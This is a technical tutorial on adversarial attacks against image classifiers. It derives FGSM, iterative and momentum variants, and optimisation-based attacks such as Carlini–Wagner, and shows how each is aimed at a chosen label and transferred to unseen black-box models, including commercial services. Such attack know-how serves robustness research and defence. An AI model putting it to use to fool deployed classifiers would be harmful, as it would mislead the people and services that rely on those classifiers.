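# Turning untargeted adversarial attacks into targeted black-box transfer attacks

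## Classifiers, perturbations and the black-box transfer setting

An adversarial attack makes a small, deliberate change to an input so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Researchers have studied image classifiers most. A change that people barely notice can make a classifier mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand, called the target class. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the change on a surrogate model and then tries the altered image on a victim model that they can neither inspect nor query. Untargeted attacks often work on the victim too, but targeted attacks usually fail to make it give the chosen label. Researchers have developed many methods to address this since 2016.

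### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A colour image 299 pixels square, a common size in this literature, has 268,203 numbers. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, which most code divides by 255 to get a value between 0 and 1. The network processes this list through many layers of arithmetic, using millions of stored numbers called weights. The last linear layer produces one score for each class, called a logit. A model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, normally has 1,000 logits.

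Logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, that is, positive numbers that add up to one. If z_i is the logit of class i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

and the predicted label, written f(x) for an image x, is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. Suppose a toy classifier has three classes and gives "cat" a logit of 4, "dog" 2 and "fox" 1. The softmax makes these 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. Adding the same constant to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences matter. For a targeted attack the difference to watch is the logit margin, the target class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. If the attacker wants "dog", the margin here is 2 − 4 = −2, and the label becomes "dog" once the margin rises above zero.

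Cross-entropy measures how badly the probabilities fit a given label. For a single label y, it is −log p_y. In the toy case, the cross-entropy is 0.17 for "cat", 2.17 for "dog" and 3.17 for "fox". It approaches zero as the model puts all its probability on the label, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks. Training with this loss justifies reading the softmax output as the probability of each label given the image, but this interpretation fails on adversarial inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attacked a network that classified handwritten digits. It misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

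### Moving the pixels while the weights stay fixed

Training a classifier and attacking it are nearly the same computation, with the roles of the weights and the image swapped. In their MIT lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) write the two problems in matching form. Training adjusts the weights θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y) over many images. An attack holds θ fixed and adjusts a perturbation δ, a list of numbers added to the pixels of one image, to maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y).

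Untargeted and targeted attacks both use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which has one entry for every pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly and the others stayed fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for training, finds all the entries in one backward pass through the network. An untargeted attack then changes the pixels to raise the loss on the true label, while a targeted attack changes them to lower the loss on the target class. Attackers can also differentiate quantities other than cross-entropy. In lecture slides, the University of Oslo (2021) advises students to climb the gradient of the target class's logit instead of its softmax probability, and leaves the reason as an exercise. Backpropagation needs the network's weights in every case, so an attacker who lacks the victim's weights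 needs a surrogate.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the large effect of barely visible changes to the number of pixels in an image. If a linear unit has n weights of average size m, and each input shifts by ε in whichever direction raises the output, the output rises by εmn. The effect therefore grows in proportion to n, even though no pixel moves by more than ε.

### How far the pixels may move

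Without some limit the attacker could just replace the photograph, so every attack works within a perturbation budget. Most papers on transfer set it with the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single value:

max_i |x'_i − x_i| ≤ ε

where x' is the altered image. Under this rule the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than ε. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. It limits the total and lets a few pixels move a long way. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) developed attacks for both norms and for a third, L0, which counts the pixels that change at all.

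Two perturbations can rank in opposite orders under the L2 and L∞ norms. Changing one colour value from 0 to 1 gives an L2 distance of 1 and an L∞ distance of 1, the largest possible. Changing every value of a 299×299-pixel image by 16/255 gives an L∞ distance of 0.063 but an L2 distance of about 32.

The usual budget is now 16 on the 0–255 scale, which is not tiny. Pixel values in eight-bit images are whole numbers on that scale, so the attacker can move each one up to sixteen steps in either direction.

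Some older results come from perturbations above this limit. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016), the first study of whether target labels transfer, measured distortion as the root mean square change per value. In its main untargeted comparisons, this distortion averaged about 23 on the 0–255 scale. A root mean square cannot exceed the largest single change, so an attack within the L∞ budget of 16 cannot reach 23. The paper's success rates were therefore measured with larger perturbations than those in most later papers.

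### Two goals and three kinds of access

Liu and colleagues wrote the two goals as constraints on the altered image. With y for the true label and t for the target class, the untargeted goal is

f(x') ≠ y

and the targeted goal is

f(x') = t, where t ≠ y

with x' inside the budget in both cases. On a model with 1,000 classes, 999 labels satisfy the untargeted constraint and exactly one satisfies the targeted constraint. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, but most untargeted successes land on some class that nobody asked for.

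How hard either goal is depends on what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack they have everything: architecture, weights and gradients. In a query-based attack they have no gradients but can submit images to the victim and adjust them according to what comes back. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark of more than a hundred transfer methods, divide query-based attacks into score-based ones, which use the victim's logits, and decision-based ones, which use only its label. In a transfer attack the attacker gets no answers at all. They build the image on one or more surrogates, and the victim's first response to it is the result. (Many papers call the victim the "target model", which is easy to confuse with the target class.)

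One well-known technique falls between the last two settings. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, sent 800 queries to a commercial classifier, trained a substitute model on the returned labels, and computed adversarial examples on the substitute. The last step is transfer, but the substitute resembles the victim because of those queries. Liu and colleagues built their surrogates without queries, and *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes their setting as one where the attacker knows nothing about the victim, its training process or its data. Nearly all work on targeted transfer uses this stricter setting.

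### Counting successes

The untargeted success rate is the share of adversarial examples that the victim misclassifies. The targeted success rate is the share that the victim assigns to the target class. For N images,

untargeted rate = (1/N) Σ_k [f(x'_k) ≠ y_k]

targeted rate = (1/N) Σ_k [f(x'_k) = t_k]

where a bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false.

Papers report these quantities under several names, and "success rate" alone can be ambiguous. For untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues report "accuracy", the share of adversarial images that the victim still classifies correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. When they built images on ResNet-152 and tested them on VGG-16 (two standard ImageNet networks), the accuracy was 19%, an untargeted success rate of 81%. Their "matching rate" is the targeted success rate, so a higher figure means a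 stronger attack. Wang and colleagues define "attack success rate" by a formula that counts any misclassification, although their benchmark also covers targeted attacks.

The untargeted rate can also be inflated, because a photograph that the victim misclassifies even when unaltered still counts as a success. Liu and colleagues avoided this by using only images that all five of their models classified correctly. The targeted rate is much less affected, because the victim's own errors seldom match the label the attacker chose.

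### The first reports of transfer

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" and found that these examples transfer between networks. They trained several small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, built images that fooled one network every time, and tested them on the others. Images built on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units fooled a similar network with 100 units per layer 20.3% of the time. The rate in the other direction was 6.6%. Larger random noise fooled neither network.

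They then split the training set into two halves and trained a network on each. Adversarial images built to fool one network fooled the other 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the perturbations by roughly two thirds, the rate rose to 43%, while noise of the new size reached only 2.7%. So both networks responded to something in the perturbations, but the effect depended largely on perturbation size. These figures count any misclassification, even though the paper's optimisation problem fixes a target label in advance.

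Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a shallow softmax classifier and a deep network both misclassified an adversarial example, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. They proposed that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier, so a perturbation direction that fools one fools the others in the same way. Their datasets had only ten classes, and Liu and colleagues later disputed this explanation for ImageNet models.

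Papernot and colleagues showed that adversarial examples can transfer between different kinds of model. They tested transfer among neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers on MNIST. Decision trees misclassified between 47% and 89% of the examples, depending on the source model. Neural networks were the most robust, misclassifying between 1% and 38%.

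These results matter for any company that keeps its weights secret. Secrecy rules out white-box attacks and query limits hamper query-based ones, but neither hinders an attacker who does all the computing on their own machine. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the images built on a substitute. Papernot and colleagues also point out that defences on the victim don't change the substitute, so the attacker still has clean gradients. With their 800 queries, they reached misclassification rates of 96.19% on Amazon's service and 88.94% on Google's. The researchers had created the victim models in these experiments under their own accounts, so they knew the training data, which real attackers often would not. Liu and colleagues removed this advantage by transferring images to Clarifai.com, a commercial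 service whose model, training data and labels were unknown to them.

### The usual test

Most papers on targeted transfer use the same 1,000 images, which come from a 2017 competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the event. Google Brain, the organiser, wanted a task for which good classifiers already existed, but with photographs that no entrant could have trained on. Its staff collected images that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with a pretrained ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. Entrants received 1,000 images for development, and the organisers kept another 5,000 secret for the final scoring. Each image in the targeted track had an assigned target class. The perturbation budget was 4, 8, 12 or 16 on the 0–255 scale, depending on the batch,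 and most later work uses 16.

The code library CleverHans distributes the public set, which is called the "ImageNet-compatible dataset". In a typical experiment, the researcher picks one network as the surrogate, runs the attack on all 1,000 images with ε = 16, and feeds the results to victims with other designs. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) uses four convolutional networks: ResNet50, DenseNet121, VGGNet16 and Inception-v3. Wang and colleagues add five defences and vision transformers, whose architecture is quite different. They run untargeted attacks for 10 steps and targeted attacks for 300.

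With 1,000 images, one percentage point is ten images. Many attacks also involve random choices, so the same method can score slightly differently from run to run. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports the average of five runs for this kind of test.

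## Gradient-sign attacks and how they are aimed at a chosen class

The simplest transfer attack computes one gradient on the surrogate and uses it to move every pixel value up or down by the same amount, in the direction that helps the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it in 2014 as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and many later attacks repeat or modify its single step. The untargeted and targeted forms follow from the same short derivation.

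### One step from a linear approximation

Write loss(x, y) for the surrogate's cross-entropy on image x with label y, leaving out the weights because they stay fixed. Let g be the gradient of this loss with respect to x. For a small perturbation δ,

loss(x + δ, y) ≈ loss(x, y) + Σ_i g_i δ_i

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible while every |δ_i| stays at or below ε. The L∞ limit applies to each pixel value separately, so the attacker can maximise each term on its own. If g_i is positive, the best choice is δ_i = ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is −ε. The result is FGSM:

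x' = x + ε sign(∇_x loss(x, y))

The sign function replaces each entry g_i of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. Under the approximation, the loss rises by ε Σ_i |g_i|. A pixel value that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly, because the limit ε applies to each value separately.

Under an L2 limit, the pixel values share one total, so the best perturbation is proportional to the gradient itself:

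x' = x + ε g / ‖g‖_2

Liu and colleagues call this the fast gradient method, and the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists it as "Fast Gradient L2".

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the clean digits. FGSM with ε at a quarter of the brightness range raised the error rate to 99%.

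FGSM works less well against deep networks on ImageNet. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports an error rate of about 63% to 69% for FGSM with budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale. If the loss rose linearly, a budget sixteen times larger should have caused errors on most of the remaining images.

### Changing the label and the sign

For the targeted form, the attacker puts the target class t in place of the true label and goes down the loss instead of up:

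x' = x − ε sign(∇_x loss(x, t))

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, gives the same two changes for converting all gradient-sign attacks into targeted ones. Both changes are needed, because lowering the loss on the true label makes the surrogate more confident in the correct answer, and raising the loss on t pushes the image away from t.

The two forms generally move the image along different lines, which becomes clear once the gradient of the cross-entropy is written out. With p_i for the probability of class i and ∇z_i for the gradient of its logit,

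untargeted: ∇_x loss(x, y) = Σ_i p_i (∇z_i − ∇z_y)

targeted: −∇_x loss(x, t) = Σ_i p_i (∇z_t − ∇z_i)

The untargeted attack moves away from the true class and towards the other classes, weighted by their current probabilities. The most probable of these therefore has the most influence, and the image tends to end up in a class to which the surrogate already gave a relatively high probability. The targeted attack moves towards t and away from the classes that currently have most of the probability, even if t starts with far less than any of them.

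The targeted form has the practical advantage of not needing the true label. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on FGSM images made with the true labels and found that it later classified such images more accurately than clean ones, because the perturbations revealed the labels. They named this effect label leaking. To avoid it, they recommend one-step attacks that don't use the true label, and in their main experiments they targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

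### A surrogate small enough to work by hand

As an example, a linear surrogate has three inputs, which can take any value, unlike pixels, and three classes. Each class's logit is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights (1, 1, 0) for class A, (1, 0, 1) for B and (0, −1, −1) for C. For the input (1, 0.5, 0.2), the logits are 1.5, 1.2 and −0.7, so the surrogate predicts A. The softmax probabilities are 54% for A, 40% for B and 6% for C.

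The gradient of the loss on A is about (−0.06, −0.52, 0.34), and its signs are (−, −, +). With ε = 0.2, untargeted FGSM changes the input to (0.8, 0.3, 0.4). The logit of A falls to 1.1 while the logit of B stays at 1.2, so the label becomes B.

To target C, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss on C, about (0.94, 1.48, 1.34), and subtracts 0.2 times its signs from the input. All three signs are positive, so every input value falls by 0.2, to (0.8, 0.3, 0). C's score rises to −0.3, but A's is still higher, at 1.1.

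| Attack | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.7 | A |
| Untargeted FGSM, ε = 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | −0.7 | B |
| FGSM aimed at B, ε = 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | −0.7 | B |
| FGSM aimed at C, ε = 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 | −0.3 | A |
| FGSM aimed at C, ε = 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 | C |

Along the line towards C, the logit of A is 1.5 − 2ε and that of C is −0.7 + 2ε. C overtakes A only when ε exceeds 0.55, whereas B overtakes A at 0.15 under the untargeted attack. No attack can make C overtake A with a smaller ε, because the difference between the weights of C and A is (−1, −2, −1), so a budget of ε can close the gap of 2.2 by at most 4ε. In this toy example, the targeted attack fails at ε = 0.2 only because C is too far away.

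### Why one step misses the target class on the surrogate itself

One-step targeted attacks rarely succeed on real networks, even with a large perturbation budget. Liu and colleagues applied the fast gradient method to five ImageNet networks and tested each image on the network they had used to build it. The untargeted form fooled these networks 95% to 99% of the time, but the targeted form, with perturbations of about the same size, produced the chosen label for only 1 image in 100 on each network. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) used FGSM to attack six surrogates at once with a budget of 48, three times the usual one, and the targeted success rate on those surrogates never rose above 0.5%.

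Liu and colleagues attribute these failures to how little of the space a one-step attack searches. Once the attacker has computed the gradient, the only remaining choice is how far to go, so every candidate image lies on a single line. In the toy surrogate, the logits of B and C don't change along the untargeted line, so no value of ε produces C. A's logit stays 0.3 above B's along the line towards C, so B never appears there.

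For each real network they tested, Liu and colleagues counted the different labels it gave to points in a plane around one photograph of an anemone fish. One axis of the plane followed the gradient of VGG-16, and the other was a random direction at right angles to it.

| Network | Labels found in the plane, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 9 |
| VGG-16 | 10 |
| ResNet-152 | 10 |
| ResNet-101 | 21 |
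| GoogLeNet | 21 |

Each plane therefore lacked at least 979 of the 1,000 labels, and a line inside a plane can't meet more labels than the plane contains. This is only partial evidence about targeted FGSM, because it concerns one photograph and the axis is the untargeted gradient. A targeted attacker uses a line chosen to favour t, so t should appear there more often than a label picked at random, but the 1% success rate shows that this advantage is rarely enough.

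The linear approximation also breaks down before the step ends. FGSM moves to the edge of the budget using only the gradient at the original image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the linear pieces a network has between an image and its FGSM version. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation assumes that the network is linear in this neighbourhood, but the path crossed many pieces, and tended to cross significantly more than paths in random directions. The count doesn't show how inaccurate the approximation becomes, since neighbouring pieces could have nearly the same slope.

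Liu and colleagues have more direct evidence that the slope changes. When they moved the image backwards along VGG-16's gradient, which should have made the correct label more secure, the image left that label's region much sooner than when they moved it in a random direction. Dong and colleagues found that FGSM's success on its own surrogate declined once the perturbation became large.

An inaccurate gradient harms an untargeted attack less than a targeted one, because almost any misdirected step still produces a wrong label. A targeted attack on a 1,000-class model has to raise the chosen class's logit above the 999 others. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a single perturbation usually can't align with the weight vectors of all the classes at once.

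### Taking many small steps

The remedy is to recompute the gradient along the way. The iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM), also known as the basic iterative method, starts from x_0 = x and repeats a small FGSM step of size α:

untargeted: x_{k+1} = Clip{ x_k + α sign(∇_x loss(x_k, y)) }

targeted: x_{k+1} = Clip{ x_k − α sign(∇_x loss(x_k, t)) }

The clip function moves any pixel value that is more than ε from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 255, to the nearest permitted value. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues changed each value by 1 per step and took 20 steps for an ε of 16. Wang and colleagues set the step size α to ε divided by the number of steps, which gives ten steps of 1.6. Because these steps add up to exactly 16, a pixel value can change by the full 16 only if it moves in the same direction at every step.

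Iteration would not help in the toy example, because the gradient signs never change and ten steps of 0.02 end at the same point as one step of 0.2. In a deep network the signs do change, so recomputing the gradient at each step lets the attacker change direction. In Dong and colleagues' test with a budget of 48, targeted I-FGSM produced the chosen label for more than 99% of the images on the surrogates used to compute the attack, compared with at most 0.5% for the one-step version.

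Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had introduced a targeted version with a fixed rule for choosing t in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). ImageNet has many similar classes, and an untargeted attack can succeed by turning one breed of dog into another. They wanted "more interesting mistakes", such as a dog that the classifier labels an airplane, so they chose the class with the lowest predicted probability:

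t = argmin_i p_i

and then ran targeted I-FGSM towards it. This is the iterative least-likely-class method. In the toy surrogate the least likely class is C, so the failed attack on C was its one-step form. (The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes the method as maximising the cross-entropy, but the formula printed there subtracts the gradient, which lowers it.)

Aiming at the least likely class can be an effective way to cause errors of any kind, even though that class is a hard target. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reports that a normally trained Inception v3 classified 29.5% of images correctly after the one-step version with a budget of 16, and 0.7% after the iterative version. Any misclassification lowers these figures, whether or not the network gave the least likely label.

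Another variant changes only the starting point. It draws a random perturbation u with no entry larger than ε, and begins at

x_0 = x + u

before repeating the I-FGSM updates, with a plus sign and y for an untargeted attack or a minus sign and t for a targeted one. In their report on the NIPS 2017 competition, Kurakin and colleagues credit Mądry's group with showing that the random start improves I-FGSM significantly. Researchers usually call this attack projected gradient descent (PGD). The report finds the name confusing, because projected gradient descent is also the general term for any method that takes gradient steps and returns to the permitted region after each one. I-FGSM does that too, with the clip function as its projection.

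### Adding momentum

Plain I-FGSM discards each gradient after using it. Dong and colleagues kept a running total instead and called the result MI-FGSM, for momentum iterative fast gradient sign method. Starting from m_0 = 0, the untargeted attack repeats two updates:

m_{k+1} = μ m_k + ∇_x loss(x_k, y) / ‖∇_x loss(x_k, y)‖_1

x_{k+1} = x_k + α sign(m_{k+1})

The targeted attack again replaces y with t and reverses the step:

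m_{k+1} = μ m_k + ∇_x loss(x_k, t) / ‖∇_x loss(x_k, t)‖_1

x_{k+1} = x_k − α sign(m_{k+1})

(In the paper's own targeted formula, the gradient symbol is missing from the top of the fraction, evidently a misprint.)

Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values, gives every gradient the same weight in the total, so a few unusually large ones can't dominate. The decay factor μ controls how quickly old gradients fade. At μ = 0 the attack reduces to I-FGSM, and at μ = 1 it adds up all the normalised gradients so far. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 and found that untargeted transfer peaked at around 1. They also measured the angle between successive updates, which showed that momentum kept the direction steadier.

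MI-FGSM became well known through the NIPS 2017 competition. The organisers' report confirms that TSAIL, a Tsinghua University team that included Dong, finished first in both attack tracks. TSAIL scored 0.782 in the untargeted track, which had 91 entries, and 0.402 in the targeted track, which had 65. A score of 1 would mean success on every image against every defence. The organisers' best baselines scored 0.346 in the untargeted track, with FGSM, and 0.200 in the targeted track, with a 20-step iterative attack.

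TSAIL's targeted win is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. The team's members write that they saw no transfer in their targeted attacks, so they directly attacked several commonly used networks whose weights they had. Their score of 0.402 probably depends heavily on how many defences used those networks or close relatives of them. Every targeted entry also failed to produce the chosen label even once against at least one defence.

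TSAIL's targeted entry also departed from the formula above. It divided each gradient by its standard deviation and rounded the running total to a whole number between −2 and 2. Each step could therefore leave a pixel value unchanged or move it by one or two units, whereas the sign function moves almost every value by exactly one.

### Fitting the surrogate too closely

More steps make an attack much stronger on the surrogate but can weaken it on a victim. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues concluded that iterative attacks transfer somewhat less well than one-step attacks, and they recommended one-step attacks for black-box use. Within a year, Dong and colleagues showed that an iterative attack with momentum can transfer better than a one-step attack. When they built untargeted images on Inception v3 and tested them on Inception v4, the one-step FGSM succeeded 28.2% of the time, the iterative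 I-FGSM 22.8%, and MI-FGSM, which adds momentum, 48.8%.

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues reproduces this order with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a budget of 16, and ten steps for the iterative attacks. The figures below are untargeted success rates in per cent. The last column is the mean over the benchmark's twelve victims (seven ordinary networks and five defences).

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT (a vision transformer) | Mean of 12 victims |
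|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 28.7 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 21.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 33.1 |

The benchmark's average includes the surrogate, which makes I-FGSM look better than it does on the victims alone. I-FGSM trails FGSM by 2.6 percentage points on that average (27.7% against 30.3%), but by 7.0 points on the victims. One of the defences, an adversarially trained network, has nearly the same error rate under each attack (40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6%), and it would probably make most of those errors on unaltered photographs too.

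Dong and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing an attack to training a model. The perturbation corresponds to the weights, the surrogate to the training data, and the victim to the test data. FGSM underfits because one gradient can't capture enough of the surrogate to fool it reliably. I-FGSM overfits because it follows every local detail of ResNet-50's loss, and many of those details don't exist in VGG-16. It fools ResNet-50 almost every time, but its success rate is 63 percentage points lower on VGG-16, while FGSM does slightly better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50.

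In Liu and colleagues' maps of the plane around the anemone fish, the region that VGG-16 labels correctly contains a small hole where it gives a wrong label. The other four networks have no hole there. An iterative attack on VGG-16 could settle in the hole and stop transferring. Dong and colleagues argue that momentum helps an attack move past such places, because the accumulated gradients keep it moving in the same direction. In their experiments, I-FGSM's success on victim models gradually fell as the number of steps rose from one to ten, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. *Adversarial Examples* reports a related weakness of iterative attacks, whose perturbations do not survive being photographed, while FGSM's do.

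Part of the difference may instead come from how much of the budget each attack uses. FGSM moves practically every pixel value by the full 16. In the benchmark's version of I-FGSM, a value that goes up in seven steps and down in three ends only 6.4 from where it began. Momentum reduces these reversals, which makes the perturbations larger in the L2 norm. Dong and colleagues suggest that this may help transfer, and Szegedy and colleagues had already found that transfer rose steeply with perturbation size. Reversals could also help explain why I-FGSM's success falls with more steps if the steps shrink as their number grows, because a larger number of small steps leaves more room for reversals.

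I-FGSM's perturbations fool the surrogate, ResNet-50, twice as often as FGSM's do, but they fool VGG-16 only two thirds as often. Their size can't fully explain this, so their direction must suit the surrogate in particular.

An untargeted attacker could avoid overfitting to the surrogate by taking a single step and accepting a lower success rate on it. A single step almost never produces the target class, even on the surrogate, so a targeted attacker has to iterate and find another way to keep the perturbation from depending on details specific to the surrogate.

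## Optimisation-based attacks and how they are aimed at a chosen class

Gradient-sign attacks fix the largest permitted change to the input, then move the surrogate's loss as far as they can within that limit. Optimisation-based attacks instead minimise the size of the change together with a loss. The attack that introduced adversarial examples for deep networks was optimisation-based and targeted from the start.

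### Box-constrained L-BFGS

With pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, Szegedy and colleagues set this problem for an image x and a target class t:

minimise ‖δ‖_2 subject to f(x + δ) = t and 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every i

The solution is the closest image to x that the classifier labels t. An optimiser can't follow gradients towards the condition on the label, because the predicted label stays constant and then jumps. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a loss that falls gradually as the classifier's output moves towards t:

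minimise c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t) subject to 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every i

They solved this with a version of L-BFGS that keeps each variable within fixed limits (the "box"). L-BFGS is a standard optimiser that estimates the curvature of the objective from recent gradients. The constant c sets how heavily the objective penalises the size of the change. If c is very large, leaving the image alone minimises the objective. If c is tiny, the classifier gives the label t but the change is larger than necessary. The attacker therefore solves the problem repeatedly with different values of c. The paper describes this as a search for the smallest c that produces t, but c multiplies the size of the change here, so the closest image comes from the largest c that still works. The procedure would find the smallest change if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), but a deep network's loss is not, so the change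 it finds is small but not necessarily the smallest.

The changes were still tiny. AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, labelled every photograph in an altered set "ostrich", with an average root-mean-square change over 64 examples of 0.0065, or about 1.7 on the 0–255 scale.

*Adversarial Examples* gives two ways to make such an attack untargeted. The attacker can run the targeted attack for several classes and keep the result with the smallest change, or minimise the probability of the true class in a single run.

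### A matching pair of objectives

Liu and colleagues wrote the untargeted and targeted attacks side by side:

untargeted: minimise λ d(x, x') − log(1 − p_y)

targeted: minimise λ d(x, x') − log p_t

Here d is a distance between the two images and λ is its weight. The targeted loss is the cross-entropy on t. The untargeted loss is −log(1 − p_y), which approaches its minimum of zero as the true class loses all its probability. Reversing the sign of the cross-entropy on y would instead give log p_y, which has no lower limit and could outweigh any distance.

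The gradients of the two untargeted losses point in the same direction, but Liu and colleagues' version multiplies the gradient by p_y/(1 − p_y). This factor is 99 when the surrogate gives the true class a probability of 99%, and about 0.01 when that probability is 1%. The attack therefore pushes the image strongly while the surrogate is confident in the true class, and hardly at all once that class has become unlikely. In the three-class toy surrogate, where A, B and C start at 54%, 40% and 6%, their untargeted loss is 0.78 and the loss for target C is 2.82.

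Liu and colleagues set λ to 0 in all their experiments with this approach, which removes the distance from the objective. They had found that if Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable, starts at the original image, it ends near it anyway. The learning rate, which scales Adam's steps, determined the size of the change. A rate of 0.125 gave root-mean-square changes of 1.2 to 1.6 on the 0–255 scale, and a rate of 4, over 100 iterations, gave about 23.

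They also tried an objective that aims for a particular size τ by penalising both smaller and larger changes:

minimise −log(1 − p_y) + λ_1 max(τ − d, 0) + λ_2 max(d − τ, 0)

The resulting images transferred about as well as those from the simpler method.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner returned to the search for the closest image in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Their L2 attack solves

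minimise ‖x' − x‖_2² + c · g(x')

where g is a margin term computed from the logits:

g(x') = max( max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, −κ )

The difference max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t is the negative of the logit margin, so it is negative when t has the largest logit. The outer maximum keeps g from falling below −κ, where κ ≥ 0 is a confidence parameter that the attacker chooses.

In the toy surrogate, the original logits are 1.5 for A, 1.2 for B and −0.7 for C. If the target is C, the strongest rival is A, and the attack has to close a gap of g = 1.5 − (−0.7) = 2.2. The image that FGSM produced with ε = 0.6 has logits of 0.3, 0 and 0.5, so C already leads and the difference is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. With κ = 0, the outer maximum raises this to 0, where g has zero gradient, and the distance term pulls the image back towards the original until C only just leads. With κ = 1, g is −0.2 and can still fall to −1, so the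 attack pushes the image deeper into C's region until C leads by 1.

Cross-entropy has no such cut-off. On the same image, C has a probability of 41%, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.89. The loss keeps falling towards zero as C gets further ahead.

Carlini and Wagner chose the margin term after comparing seven loss functions on 1,000 MNIST examples. With randomly chosen target digits, attacks using either the margin term or cross-entropy always succeeded, but the average L2 change was 3.47 with the margin term and 4.35 with cross-entropy. They explain that a fixed c only works well if the loss and the distance keep roughly the same relative importance throughout the search. The comparison measured the size of the change on a network whose weights the attacker has, and did not test transfer.

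**Keeping pixel values valid.** The attack has to keep every value between 0 and 1. Clipping the image after each step can interfere with optimisers that accumulate past gradients, because the image no longer matches the step they computed. Carlini and Wagner instead write each pixel value as

x'_i = ½ (tanh(w_i) + 1)

and optimise w_i, which can be any number. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel value always lies between 0 and 1. A w_i of 0 gives 0.5, and a w_i of 2 gives 0.98. The substitution made little difference in their MNIST test, where clipping after each step gave an average change of 3.41, slightly below the 3.47 with tanh. It also enforces only the valid pixel range. Nothing in the L2 attack stops an individual value from moving by more than 16 on the 0–255 scale.

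**Choosing c.** In this objective c multiplies the loss, so a larger c favours success over closeness to the original input. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger changes than necessary, because the first steps reduced the loss greedily without accounting for the distance. Carlini and Wagner therefore use 20 rounds of binary search to find the smallest c that works. Each round runs Adam for 10,000 iterations, after which they lower c if the attack succeeded and raise it if it failed.

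The optimiser treats pixel values as continuous, so the attacker has to round them afterwards. Rounding degrades the result slightly, and because the changes to the image are so small, this can make the attack fail. When it does, Carlini and Wagner adjust one pixel value at a time until the attack works again.

For the L∞ norm, gradient descent on the norm works poorly because the norm depends only on the largest change. The optimiser reduces that change while another grows, and then the two swap roles. Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ, and multiply τ by 0.9 whenever all the changes are below it.

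### The untargeted variant and the price of a chosen label

Carlini and Wagner concentrate on targeted attacks and describe an untargeted attack as a faster, often less accurate way of attacking every wrong class and keeping the closest result. The margin term converts easily. The true class takes the place of the strongest rival, and any other class may overtake it:

g(x') = max( z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i, −κ )

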